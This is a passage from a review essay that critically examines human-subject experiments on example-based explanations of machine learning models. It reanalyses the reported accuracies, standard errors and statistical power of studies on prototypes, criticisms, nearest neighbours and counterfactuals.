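| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Examples won by a wide margin for three kinds of data but lost to both LIME and SHAP for tweets. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the input, while LIME marked words whose sentiment people recognised. All the examples were nearest neighbours, so the study provides no evidence about prototypes or criticisms. It also left out tabular data, for which Karolczak and Stefanowski want to use prototypes.

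The heartbeat result makes it especially doubtful that participants preferred examples because they understood the model. Jeyakumar and colleagues did not expect ordinary participants to be able to judge these recordings, so they included the true label in the attention checks. Participants still chose the examples 84.8% of the time. They probably noticed that the traces looked alike, which doesn't require knowing why the network classified a heartbeat as abnormal.

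Jeyakumar and colleagues also suggest that people marked feature attributions down for highlighting the wrong things. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, an attribution method might highlight the sky, while people would expect the aeroplane to matter. They would reject this attribution in favour of three similar aeroplanes whether or not the network relies on the sky. They would be right to do so if the attribution is misleading, but if the network really does rely on the sky, the attribution has exposed an important weakness and they have chosen the less informative explanation. Jeyakumar and colleagues say that their results show which methods appeal most to non-experts, not which are better.

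### What people take examples to mean

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, asked 1,150 users of QuickDraw how well they felt they understood the system. QuickDraw is a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Some users saw normative explanations, which are training drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Others saw comparative explanations, which are similar-looking drawings of other objects.

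When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative explanations felt they understood the system better. Comparative explanations did not always improve people's opinion of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because these explanations sometimes exposed its limitations.

Suppose someone draws an avocado that the network fails to recognise. Normative examples would show her other people's avocados, so she would learn what avocado drawings usually look like. Comparative examples might show her pears, so she would learn that her avocado resembles drawings the network classifies as pears. She would learn more about the network's mistake from the pears, but normative examples, like the avocados, made people feel they understood the network. People who saw normative explanations also rated the system as more capable, even though they had just watched it fail and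 the examples did not improve it.

Normative examples, like prototypes, represent a class, but the study did not establish whether people know what these examples are meant to represent. Interviews reported in *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) suggest that many do not. In 2019, the researchers interviewed 32 people around Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI, for a little over an hour each on average. The participants considered AI tools for four tasks: pricing a house, estimating their diabetes risk, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car and learning to recognise birds. For each task, they saw cards with different forms of explanation, then chose and ranked the ones they found useful. The cards were mock-ups with invented content, so the interviews show how people read each form of explanation, but not whether it helped them understand a working model.

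One card showed similar examples (nearest neighbours) and another showed typical examples (prototypes). Most participants thought both cards showed similar examples. Only a few realised that with a typical example, as one of them put it, "you're getting the average".

This confusion could mislead people. For example, an app might predict that a 33-year-old woman will develop diabetes and show her a prototype of the diabetes class, a 60-year-old man. If she thinks he is the most similar patient the app could find, she may conclude that the app has no good grounds for its prediction, even though it would show him to anyone with the same prediction. If she knows that he is a prototype, she can ask whether the model has learned enough about people like her.

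One participant did use typical examples the way Karolczak and Stefanowski hope. She said that if the typical diabetes patient were a man with factors quite different from hers, she would start to doubt whether the tool worked for her group. But according to Jin and colleagues, most participants did not realize they could use typical examples this way. A mismatch can prompt people to check more closely, but they apparently don't look for one unless somebody explains what a prototype is.

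Participants also filled in reasoning that the examples did not contain. One said that similar and typical examples were not very specific about how the AI reached its decision, but Jin and colleagues found that people compared the cases and made up a decision process themselves. Another saw birds of the same species in different colours and concluded that the AI was showing her a male and a female. She may have been right, but nothing on the card confirmed it. A participant who read about a diabetic patient much like herself said that it "got me in the gut", but the resemblance is a reason to take the prediction seriously only if the model relied on the features the two people share.

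The interviews do support part of the cognitive argument. Participants grasped the idea of a similar example immediately, and one of them said she didn't have to think before figuring it out. Typical examples even had an advantage over nearest neighbours, because neighbours with different predictions confused people, while typical examples of different classes were easier to tell apart. But according to Jin and colleagues, every participant also understood feature attributions intuitively, contrary to the idea that these are too difficult for lay people. (Some of them did misread the scores as causes. One planned to change her diet instead of going to the gym because body weight had a higher score than exercise.)

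Several participants asked for help with the comparison. They did not want to read through other people's medical records, and one suggested a table with the important features highlighted. Others wanted to see atypical cases, such as a self-driving car at night or a dog that runs into the road. These cases resemble criticisms, but a criticism does not have to be dangerous, and MMD-critic can select a dangerous situation only if the dataset contains one.

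### How people rate a counterexample

The examples so far have mostly come from models that do not classify by comparing whole cases. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) used a system that does. Given a description of someone's visit to a pub, the system found the most similar of 85 recorded visits and used it to predict whether the person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. This was a favourable test for examples because the retrieved case was the actual reason for the prediction. Each case was also easy to read, with only five features, including how much the person had drunk and whether they had eaten.

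Gates and colleagues analysed data from 89 participants, who each saw 12 predictions. The explanation was the most similar case, shown either alone or with a table of similarities and differences, a text comparing it to the input, or a counterexample (the most similar case with the opposite outcome). Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing and whether they would trust the system in future.

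Gates and colleagues had expected both the comparisons and the counterexample to raise the ratings. The table and the text made no significant difference compared with showing the case alone. Adding the counterexample lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points compared with the case alone. Compared with the case and table together, it lowered ratings on all three questions by 0.3 to 0.4 points. People liked the explanation less with the counterexample, even though a counterexample shows where the prediction might change and so should help them understand the system's behaviour.

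A lower rating was not necessarily a bad result here, because about half of the 12 predictions were wrong and participants did not know which. An explanation that helped them judge the system should have left them unconvinced about half the time. The counterexample may have given them good reason to doubt or just confused them, and the average ratings do not show which. Gates and colleagues found that ratings depended on whether the prediction was right. They suspect that wrong predictions got lower ratings, but leave this to further research. They did not test what participants had learned about the system. About 90% of the participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 37% said they could write AI code, so lay people might react differently.

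A set of prototypes and criticisms could get low ratings for a similar reason. Criticisms may have the same class and prediction as the prototypes, so they are not counterexamples in this sense. But they make the explanation more complicated, and people may find a simpler one more satisfying even if it is less accurate.

### Felt understanding and tested understanding

*See What I Mean?*, a 2025 paper, proposes a cognitive model of how people understand explanations. It distinguishes understandability, a property of an explanation, from understanding, which occurs in a person's mind if the explanation succeeds. Understanding also depends on how a program displays the explanation and on the person's goals and knowledge.

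The four user studies above, published between 2019 and 2023, recorded what people chose, felt or said. A more recent experiment shows that we may learn little from such reports. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits, with a calculator's answers as the standard. One third got no explanations, another third got empty explanations that sounded explanatory but contained no new information, and the rest got useful ones that introduced facts about how the calculation works. Everyone then took a test without help.

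People who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than those who had received empty ones, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. People with useful explanations also earned higher accuracy bonuses than people with none, although the difference in average error between those two groups was not significant. The experiment shows that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish an explanation that teaches people something from one that doesn't. It does not show how well people learn from examples, because the researchers wrote the explanations as text.

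People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people who had seen local explanations rated their understanding of a model, took a test on it and then rated their understanding lower. The explanations were feature attributions, and Karolczak and Stefanowski count this false sense of comprehension as a reason to prefer prototypes. But an example that people grasp without effort could produce the same illusion. To find out, researchers would have to test people's understanding, for example with forward simulation or error detection.

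Users can also underrate examples. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals together with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI's explanation was either four meals it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When people had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred the similar meals and trusted them more. In a separate experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. They preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar meals.

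## Experiments with and without criticisms

People can perform better with an explanation they like less, so finding out whether criticisms help requires measuring performance. Only two published experiments seem to have compared people's performance with and without criticisms. Kim and colleagues ran the first as a pilot for their 2016 paper. Stock and Cisse ran the other for a 2017 preprint, which they revised in 2018 and presented at a computer vision conference that year. Both experiments used an assignment task with photographs from ImageNet, and the neural networks they used date from around 2015.

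### The 2016 pilot

Four men took part. Each answered 21 questions, the first three of which were practice. For each question, he had to assign a new, randomly chosen photograph to one of six groups of animals as quickly and accurately as he could. He took a break after every question to avoid tiring.

Participants saw each group in one of four ways: as prototypes chosen by MMD-critic, as prototypes with criticisms, as randomly chosen photographs, or as a raw collection with 100 photographs per species. The first three conditions used the same number of photographs, so the criticisms replaced some prototypes. Every participant worked under all four conditions, in an order designed to stop practice from favouring any of them. The paper gives the results only in running text, though one reviewer asked for a table. The figures below are from that text, which Jitkrittum's slides reproduce.

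| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Random photographs | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| All photographs | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 | 0.67 |

Guessing would give 17% accuracy. People took longest with the full collection and were no more accurate than with a few random photographs, which is a reason to select examples rather than show them all. The evidence on whether criticisms help is the 12.5-point difference between the first two rows.

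That difference rests on very few answers. Four people with 18 scored questions each gave 72 answers, or about 18 per condition if the conditions shared them evenly, so 12.5 points is about two answers. An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ independent answers has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 18 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference between the first two rows is about 13 points, as large as the difference itself. Prototypes and criticisms scored 32.5 points higher than random photographs, or roughly 2.3 standard errors. So the pilot provides some evidence that a selected set with criticisms is better than a random one, but almost none that the criticisms caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues report no significance test for either comparison.

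The standard deviations are another reason for doubt. They are too small to describe individual right-or-wrong answers (an accuracy of 87.5% would give 33 points, not 20), so they probably describe differences between participants. If so, for four scores to have a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 41 points, one of the four men must have scored below 15% with prototypes only, which is worse than guessing. If he did 50 points better with criticisms and the other three scored the same in both conditions, the averages would differ by exactly 12.5 points.

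Even the number of participants is uncertain. Kim and colleagues give it as four in the paper, but as "n = 3" in their slides for a talk.

Participants also took about 20 seconds longer per question with criticisms, an increase of nearly a third. Dividing accuracy by time gives about 0.72 correct answers a minute with prototypes only and 0.64 with criticisms. The paper's definition of interpretability requires both accuracy and efficiency, but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. If the differences are real, criticisms should be included when mistakes have serious consequences, but not when someone has to sort many photographs quickly.

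The participants also answered ten survey questions, each comparing two conditions. They preferred prototypes with criticisms to the raw collection and to random photographs. The paper reports no overall preference between prototypes with criticisms and prototypes only, although one participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features of a group within the prototypes.

His comment suggests one way criticisms could work. Suppose all the prototypes of the kit fox show a large-eared animal on sand. A person cannot tell whether to look for the ears or the sand. If a criticism shows a kit fox on a road at night, with large ears but no sand, the person knows to look for the ears. This would help even with a typical photograph, as long as another group of foxes also lives on sand.

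### What the reviewers noticed

The pilot has no condition that combines prototypes with randomly chosen photographs. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that participants might have done just as well with random criticisms. In the fox example, any photograph without sand would be enough, and a random selection may well contain one. If random criticisms worked equally well, the benefit would come from variety, and the step in MMD-critic that selects criticisms would be unnecessary. The condition with only random photographs cannot settle this, because it removes the prototypes too.

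In their slides, Kim and colleagues list a human-subject comparison with outlier-detection methods as future work. In the paper, they also announce a larger user study of prototypes and criticisms together.

The reviewer who asked about random criticisms also recommended the psychology of category learning, where researchers have studied how people learn from examples and non-examples of a concept. Criticisms aren't quite non-examples, because a criticism of the kit foxes is still a kit fox. A closer match is the debate over whether people store a category as a prototype or as many remembered examples. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018), a review, describes a brain-imaging study in which typical examples mostly produced activity similar to that for other members of their category, but in one brain region the least typical examples did. The review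 suggests this may support models of categorisation that keep both typical and untypical examples. The finding makes it plausible that people can use untypical examples, but it concerns how people represent categories and doesn't show that seeing untypical members helps them learn a new category faster.

The review also mentions a hypothesis that people match the complexity of their mental representation to the complexity of the category. If that is right, criticisms should help with varied categories but not with uniform ones. The pilot was far too small to compare the two kinds of category.

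Two reviewers drew stronger conclusions from the pilot than it could support. The reviewer who had just questioned the choice of criticisms also wrote that the paper had "certainly shown that computer and human performance is better" with criticisms, but the computer test on handwritten digits did not use criticisms. Another reviewer wrote that people found the task "significantly easier". Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the pilot "shows" that MMD-critic's selections help human understanding, but in their conclusion they write only that it "suggests" a benefit.

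### A larger experiment

Stock and Cisse recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a very similar task. Each question showed six images from each of six classes, and a target image to place in one of the classes. There were seven conditions. In one, the six images were random members of the class. In the others, they were either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms, selected by one of three methods: MMD-critic, the adversarial method (which selects images whose predicted class is hard or easy to change), or the classifier's confidence.

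Stock and Cisse discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds or more than 3 minutes, which left 1,600. The table shows the share of these that were correct, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Selection method | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 55.02% (3.23) | 57.06% (3.22) | +2.04 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% (3.24) | 50.64% (3.25) | −2.54 |
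| Confidence | 52.44% (3.25) | 49.36% (3.26) | −3.08 |
| Random images | 49.80% (3.25) | – | – |

In Stock and Cisse's table, adding criticisms helps with one method and hurts with the other two, including MMD-critic, which did so well in the pilot. Yet they write that doing so "always helps to better grasp the class distribution".

A labelling mistake could explain this, because their text swaps the two adversarial figures, giving 57.06% for prototypes only. But correcting such a mistake would not make the claim true. Criticisms would have hurt with all three methods if only the adversarial labels were wrong, and would have helped with two and hurt with one if all the labels were wrong. "Always" would be true only if the table's labels were right for the adversarial method and wrong for the other two.

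### How much the differences mean

The spreads in the "Std" column appear to be standard errors, although "Std" normally stands for standard deviation. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong answers at these accuracies is about 50 points, so 3.2 can't be a standard deviation. If the 1,600 answers were split evenly among the seven conditions, each had about 229, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points, close to the reported values.

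On that reading, the experiment found no clear differences at all. The largest gap between any two conditions is 7.7 points, between criticisms with the adversarial method and criticisms with the confidence method. The standard error of that gap is

$$\sqrt{3.22^2+3.26^2}\approx 4.6$$

so the gap is 1.7 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually require. All the other gaps are smaller. This includes the lead of the adversarial method over MMD-critic, which is 6.4 points with criticisms and 1.8 without. Nor does any selection method clearly beat random images.

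The table also allows 21 comparisons between pairs of conditions, so we should expect a fairly large gap somewhere. The best and worst results differed by 7.7 points, less than the average of about 9 points expected by chance if all seven conditions were equally good.

Combining the three methods gives a fairer test of criticisms. Average accuracy was 52.4% with criticisms and 53.5% without, a difference of −1.2 points before rounding. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +4 points. So criticisms could have helped or hurt a little, but a benefit as large as the pilot's 12.5 points is very unlikely under these conditions.

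To see how large the experiment would have had to be, suppose that the true accuracies in two conditions are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means that they would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers this requires in each condition is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

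For accuracies of 57% and 50%, $n$ is about 800. With 229 answers per condition, the chance of detecting a difference of that size was only about one in three. Confirming a 2-point benefit, like the one in the table for adversarially selected criticisms, would take more than 9,000 answers per condition.

All these calculations assume the answers are independent. The real uncertainty would be larger if some workers answered many questions or some classes were unusually easy. The time limits could also distort the comparison. If criticisms slow people down, as they seemed to in the pilot, a three-minute cutoff discards more answers in the conditions with criticisms, and the discarded answers may be the careful ones. Stock and Cisse do not report response times by condition, so we can't tell whether criticisms slowed people down in their experiment too.

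### Why an assignment task may miss the benefit

In both experiments, the total number of images stayed the same, so criticisms couldn't help just by giving people more pictures to see. But this also meant that each criticism replaced a prototype. The Mechanical Turk workers who saw criticisms had only three typical images of each class instead of six. Criticisms might help people with atypical targets while the missing prototypes hurt them with typical ones, and the average would change little.

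The choice of targets matters even more. Both experiments drew targets at random, so most were presumably typical, whereas criticisms are meant to help with untypical ones. If one target in ten were untypical, and criticisms raised accuracy on those targets from 30% to 60% without affecting the rest, overall accuracy would rise by only 3 points. Detecting that rise would take about 4,400 answers per condition, compared with about 40 if all the targets were untypical.

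Neither experiment reports separate results for typical and untypical targets. In their slides, Kim and colleagues justify criticisms on the grounds that people tend to over-generalise from a few examples. Over-generalising leads to mistakes on untypical targets, so a test of this idea needs plenty of them.

Participants in both experiments had to identify the target's true group, so even a much larger version of either would not show whether people understand a model. The pilot had no classifier to explain. In the later experiment, a classifier helped choose some of the examples, but the question did not involve its output for the target.

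An explanation that teaches people more about a classifier can lead to lower scores on an assignment task, which tests how well they name the true class. If the classifier represents a class inaccurately, examples chosen with its help may pass the distortion on to the people who study them. They would then be better at predicting the classifier's output but worse at naming the true class.

### What experts found with such examples

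The best evidence that criticisms can help people understand a model is an audit in which Stock and Cisse found that their image classifier associated black people with basketball. It was a case report, and the researchers were themselves the users. They knew how the examples had been selected, had a specific suspicion to check, and counted people in the pictures instead of just looking at the pictures.

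The researchers used the adversarial method for the audit because it had done better than MMD-critic in the assignment task, though that difference may be due to chance. A better reason is that the adversarial method depends on the classifier's behaviour. MMD-critic's prototypes should resemble the training images, which were racially balanced, so they would probably not have revealed a problem.

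Stock and Cisse guess that black people may have been rarer in the other classes, so their presence made "basketball" more likely even though the basketball pictures themselves were balanced. Examples from one class, however well chosen, couldn't reveal such a cause, because it depends on the whole dataset.

The researchers also found other odd associations. The classifier often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light". They say they concentrated on racial biases because people spot these easily, and they suspect that the model has many others. The audit therefore doesn't show what share of a model's biases such examples would reveal. It also had no comparison group, so other experts might have found the same bias by looking through a random sample of correctly and incorrectly classified pictures.

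Experts can also easily read too much into criticisms. Bodria and colleagues applied MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and got many aeroplanes on white backgrounds as criticisms. They concluded that "the sky background is important for the plane". The criticisms suggest that the prototypes represent such images badly, but they can't show that a classifier relies on the sky, because MMD-critic selects them without running a classifier. Testing that would require running the classifier on aeroplanes with and without sky.

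### Since 2018

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment, although a replication may have gone unnoticed. The larger user study that Kim and colleagues announced does not seem to have appeared either. In their 2026 position paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski write that "genuine human evaluation remains rare" for explanations of models in general. They call for experiments on how the size of an explanation affects accuracy and response time. Criticisms would fit well into such experiments, since a criticism is worth including only if it helps more than another prototype would.

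Researchers still cite the pilot. *SAMOSA* (2025) presents a method for active learning, in which a program chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. The paper cites the pilot's highest accuracy as a sign that criticisms are valuable, but doesn't mention that the result came from four people. It suggests that untypical examples might help annotators label data more accurately, and leaves this to future work. An assignment task would be the right test of that idea, because an annotator's job is to give the true class.

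## Experiments on predicting and checking a model from examples

Unlike an annotator, someone who uses a classifier needs to predict its output and notice when it is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether whole examples help with this. Nearly all of them used examples chosen for a particular input, and none used criticisms. Hase and Bansal also tested prototypes on their own, as one condition in a 2020 trial of several kinds of explanation. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small classifiers or hand-written rules. People who saw examples caught more of a model's errors in some experiments and fewer in others.

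### Predicting a model's output

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious program advised them. It followed six rules, such as a lower dose before exercise and a higher dose after a short night.

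In the first experiment, participants saw 18 situations with the program's advice. A third of the participants also saw a rule that stated the relevant threshold, another third saw two past situations, and the rest got no explanation. The two past situations lay on either side of the program's decision boundary, as close as possible to the current one. For instance, if the program advised a higher dose on a hot day, one example might be another hot day on which this advice had proved correct, and the other a cooler day on which the opposite advice had proved correct. All participants then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, and for each they predicted the advice (forward simulation) and picked the factor that decided it.

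Neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice. Rules helped them identify the decisive factor, but people shown examples did no better at this than people given no explanation (p = 0.80).

These examples should have been unusually informative, because each pair enclosed a threshold much more tightly than a prototype and a criticism would. But people had to work out the threshold, combine several pairs and remember the result. Most people given rules or examples said they had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations. The task also left little to learn, since people without explanations already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time (guessing would give 33%). With about 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from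 examples.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with either score.

Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues ran the experiment with prototypes of whole classes, reported in *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2023 or later). They trained neural networks to classify 24-hour curves from three datasets: electricity demand in Italy (winter or summer), pedestrians on a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown (weekend or weekday), and power use at an electric car charging station (weekend or weekday). The 65 volunteers were informatics students and researchers.

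For each dataset, one group studied three prototypes per class, which were real curves from the centres of clusters. A second group also saw a counterfactual next to each prototype. A third group saw both and could also change points on the curves and watch the network's output change. Everyone then predicted the network's output for ten other curves without being able to go back to the prototypes. With two classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

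| What participants studied | Electricity | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

People did slightly worse when they had more to study. This may be chance, since each group had only 16 to 24 people and the paper reports no significance test. Some participants used a rule of thumb for the pedestrian curves, roughly that a sharp dip at the start means "blue". Håvardstun and colleagues suggest another explanation, that someone who edits the curves and finds exceptions to a rule like this may abandon it without finding a better one, even though it may work four times out of five. The third group also spent no more time on the task than the others, about 16 minutes for all three datasets.

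Every group saw prototypes, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the 70.2%. The electricity and pedestrian networks were also 98% and 96% accurate, so people could do well just by naming the true class.

The car charging result is more informative because that network was only 57% accurate. A person who always named the true class would have matched its output on about 57% of the curves, and the group with prototypes matched it on only 65.3%. They may have learned how the network's classification of weekends differs from the truth, or just which class it outputs more often.

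### Judging whether a model is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a much larger test of error detection. In it, 320 lay people saw photographs, each with a label from the image classifier ResNet-34 and the classifier's confidence in that label. They accepted or rejected each label. About half saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the other half saw photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

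Some participants saw only the label and the confidence. Others also saw either the three training photographs of the predicted class that were nearest according to the classifier's internal values, or one of three kinds of heatmap. Two of the heatmaps, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, were feature attributions. The third came from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the label was right.

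| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best with neighbours, significantly better than with GradCAM or the unrelated heatmap. They scored 3.6 points higher than people with no explanation, a borderline difference of about two standard errors that Nguyen and colleagues don't list as significant. On dog images, people did 4.5 points worse with neighbours than without them. Nguyen and colleagues report this difference as significant, although it is only about 1.7 standard errors when calculated from the means and standard deviations.

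Neighbours may have helped in one case and hurt in the other because of how closely they resembled the picture being classified. When the classifier labelled a bee eater "lorikeet", the neighbours were lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack, so people could see that the label was wrong. When it confused two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours looked almost exactly like the dog in the picture, which made the wrong label more convincing.

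Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours scored 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM scored 68.0%. The groups are tiny, but the researchers who saw neighbours scored nearly the same as lay people, so knowing how a program finds neighbours may not help much.

Ford and Keane varied how familiar the material was. Their 96 participants, native English speakers in the US, the UK and Ireland, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a neural network had classified each handwritten digit correctly. Half of the digits were Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, an Indian script in which some symbols for different numbers look very similar. Before each half, participants saw an average image of every numeral with its name. The network had misclassified 18 of the 42 digits, and each digit was shown with three nearest neighbours.

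| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Mean agreement with wrong readings (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Mean time on a wrong reading | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Mean helpfulness of the neighbours for a wrong reading (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

(The percentages appear to leave out undecided ratings of 3.) People missed more than half of the errors in Kannada, although they spent as long on them as on the errors in Arabic numerals. They also rated the neighbours as at least as helpful for Kannada as for Arabic numerals.

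Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not make people better at finding errors in the unfamiliar script. The experiment can't establish this because everyone saw neighbours as explanations, and people might have found fewer or more errors without them.

An earlier experiment with Arabic numerals did have a group without explanations. According to Ford and Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw neighbours rated the network's errors as less wrong than people who didn't, though they still recognised them as errors. Neighbours made no difference to ratings of correct readings. So neighbours can make a mistake look more reasonable even when people know the digits well.

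### Deciding with a model's help

People usually use a model's output to make a decision rather than grade it for its own sake. For their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave the insulin program some faulty thresholds. For example, it counted a day as hot only above 31°C instead of 26°C, so it didn't count a 28°C day as hot. The program was right two thirds of the time. A new group of 45 people practised with feedback, then chose doses for 30 situations while seeing the program's advice and any explanations.

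People followed the advice more often when they got rules or examples than when they got no explanation. Their decisions were slightly better on average, most of all with examples, but the improvement was not significant. Even a real improvement of this kind would not have shown that people understood the program, because they could have improved just by following the advice more often. Someone who follows it in 10 more situations out of 100, picked at random, gains about seven correct decisions and loses about three.

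Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) got a better result for examples in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with help from a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). For eight of the repeated decisions, they saw LIME scores with the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it.

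With neighbours, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks. With LIME, they were right on 61% of incomes and 64% of biographies, and working alone they were right on 61% and 60%. The model was right on 62.5% of these items, so people with neighbours did better than either people or the model alone. They could not have reached 71% by copying the neighbours' true labels, which would have given them 63% and 60%. Chen and colleagues call the statistics exploratory because the sample is small.

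Their published counts let readers separate the items the model got right from those it got wrong. The table combines both tasks.

| Explanation | Model right: alone | Model right: with help | Model wrong: alone | Model wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours | 68% | 88% | 49% | 44% |
| LIME | 73% | 88% | 40% | 21% |

When the model was right, people did equally well with either explanation. They did better with neighbours only when the model was wrong, making the correct decision 44% of the time, compared with 21% with LIME. About 9 points of this difference already existed when they worked alone, so the explanations did not cause that part. But on the cases the model got wrong, its help lowered their accuracy by about 19 points with LIME and only about 5 with neighbours.

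The neighbours seem to have helped mainly by showing where else the model had failed. The next table covers the 78 decisions people made with neighbours when the model was wrong.

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

People almost always overruled the model when it had been wrong about both neighbours, and seldom overruled it otherwise. They were right to treat these errors as a warning, because the model was never wrong about both neighbours of an item it got right. People also used the neighbours in other ways. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as its two neighbours, who were both professors.

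A participant could use the warning without understanding the model at all. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about forecasting can reasonably doubt today's weather forecast if the forecast was wrong on the last two days with similar clouds.

Two other experiments had less favorable results for examples. Chen and colleagues mention that Wang and Yin found example-based explanations worse than feature attributions at getting people to rely on a model appropriately. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment on stock trading in which, when the AI's confidence was high, people given examples were more likely to follow a wrong prediction than people given feature attributions or rules.

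Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. They compared decisions made without AI, with an AI that gave no explanations, and with an AI that gave examples, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals raised people's accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. Feature attributions did not raise accuracy, and none of the main findings is about examples.

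Some researchers use language models in place of participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to pretend to be a participant. The prompt contains a prediction about someone's income and two nearest neighbours with their true and predicted labels, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The model's answers can't count as evidence about people until someone compares them with real participants' answers.

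### Why the results disagree

Unfamiliar subject matter may explain why experiments disagree about whether examples help. Ford and Keane show convincingly that people find fewer errors in a script they can't read, but this would probably be true with or without examples. To test whether familiarity changes how much examples help, an experiment would have to compare people with and without examples in both a familiar and an unfamiliar domain.

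In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, showing neighbours raised participants' accuracy by 3.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.5 points on dogs. The difference between these two effects is about 2.5 standard errors. This fits the idea that examples help only in familiar domains, since most lay people know everyday objects better than dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants before each trial whether they knew the class, though, and the answers don't fit so well. On ImageNet, people with neighbours did 3.4 points better than people without when they knew the class and 4.4 points better when they didn't. With dogs, they did 5.5 points worse when they knew the breed and 3.8 points worse when they didn't. If unfamiliarity were the problem, neighbours should have hurt mainly with unknown breeds. How much the classes resemble each other may matter more. A person who has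 never heard of a lorikeet can still see that three lorikeets look nothing like the bird in the picture, whereas someone who knows what a Gordon setter is may not be able to tell it from a mountain dog. (People may also say they know a breed when they only know its name.)

Whether the model is right has a clearer effect. On unaltered photographs of dogs, people with neighbours judged correct labels more accurately than people without (79.6% against 75.1%), and wrong labels less accurately (33.0% against 41.7%). They accepted more labels of both kinds, as people did with the insulin program's advice. The effect of neighbours on overall accuracy therefore depends on how many errors the researchers include. If the model is right on a share $r$ of the items, the change is

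$$\Delta=r\,g-(1-r)\,l$$

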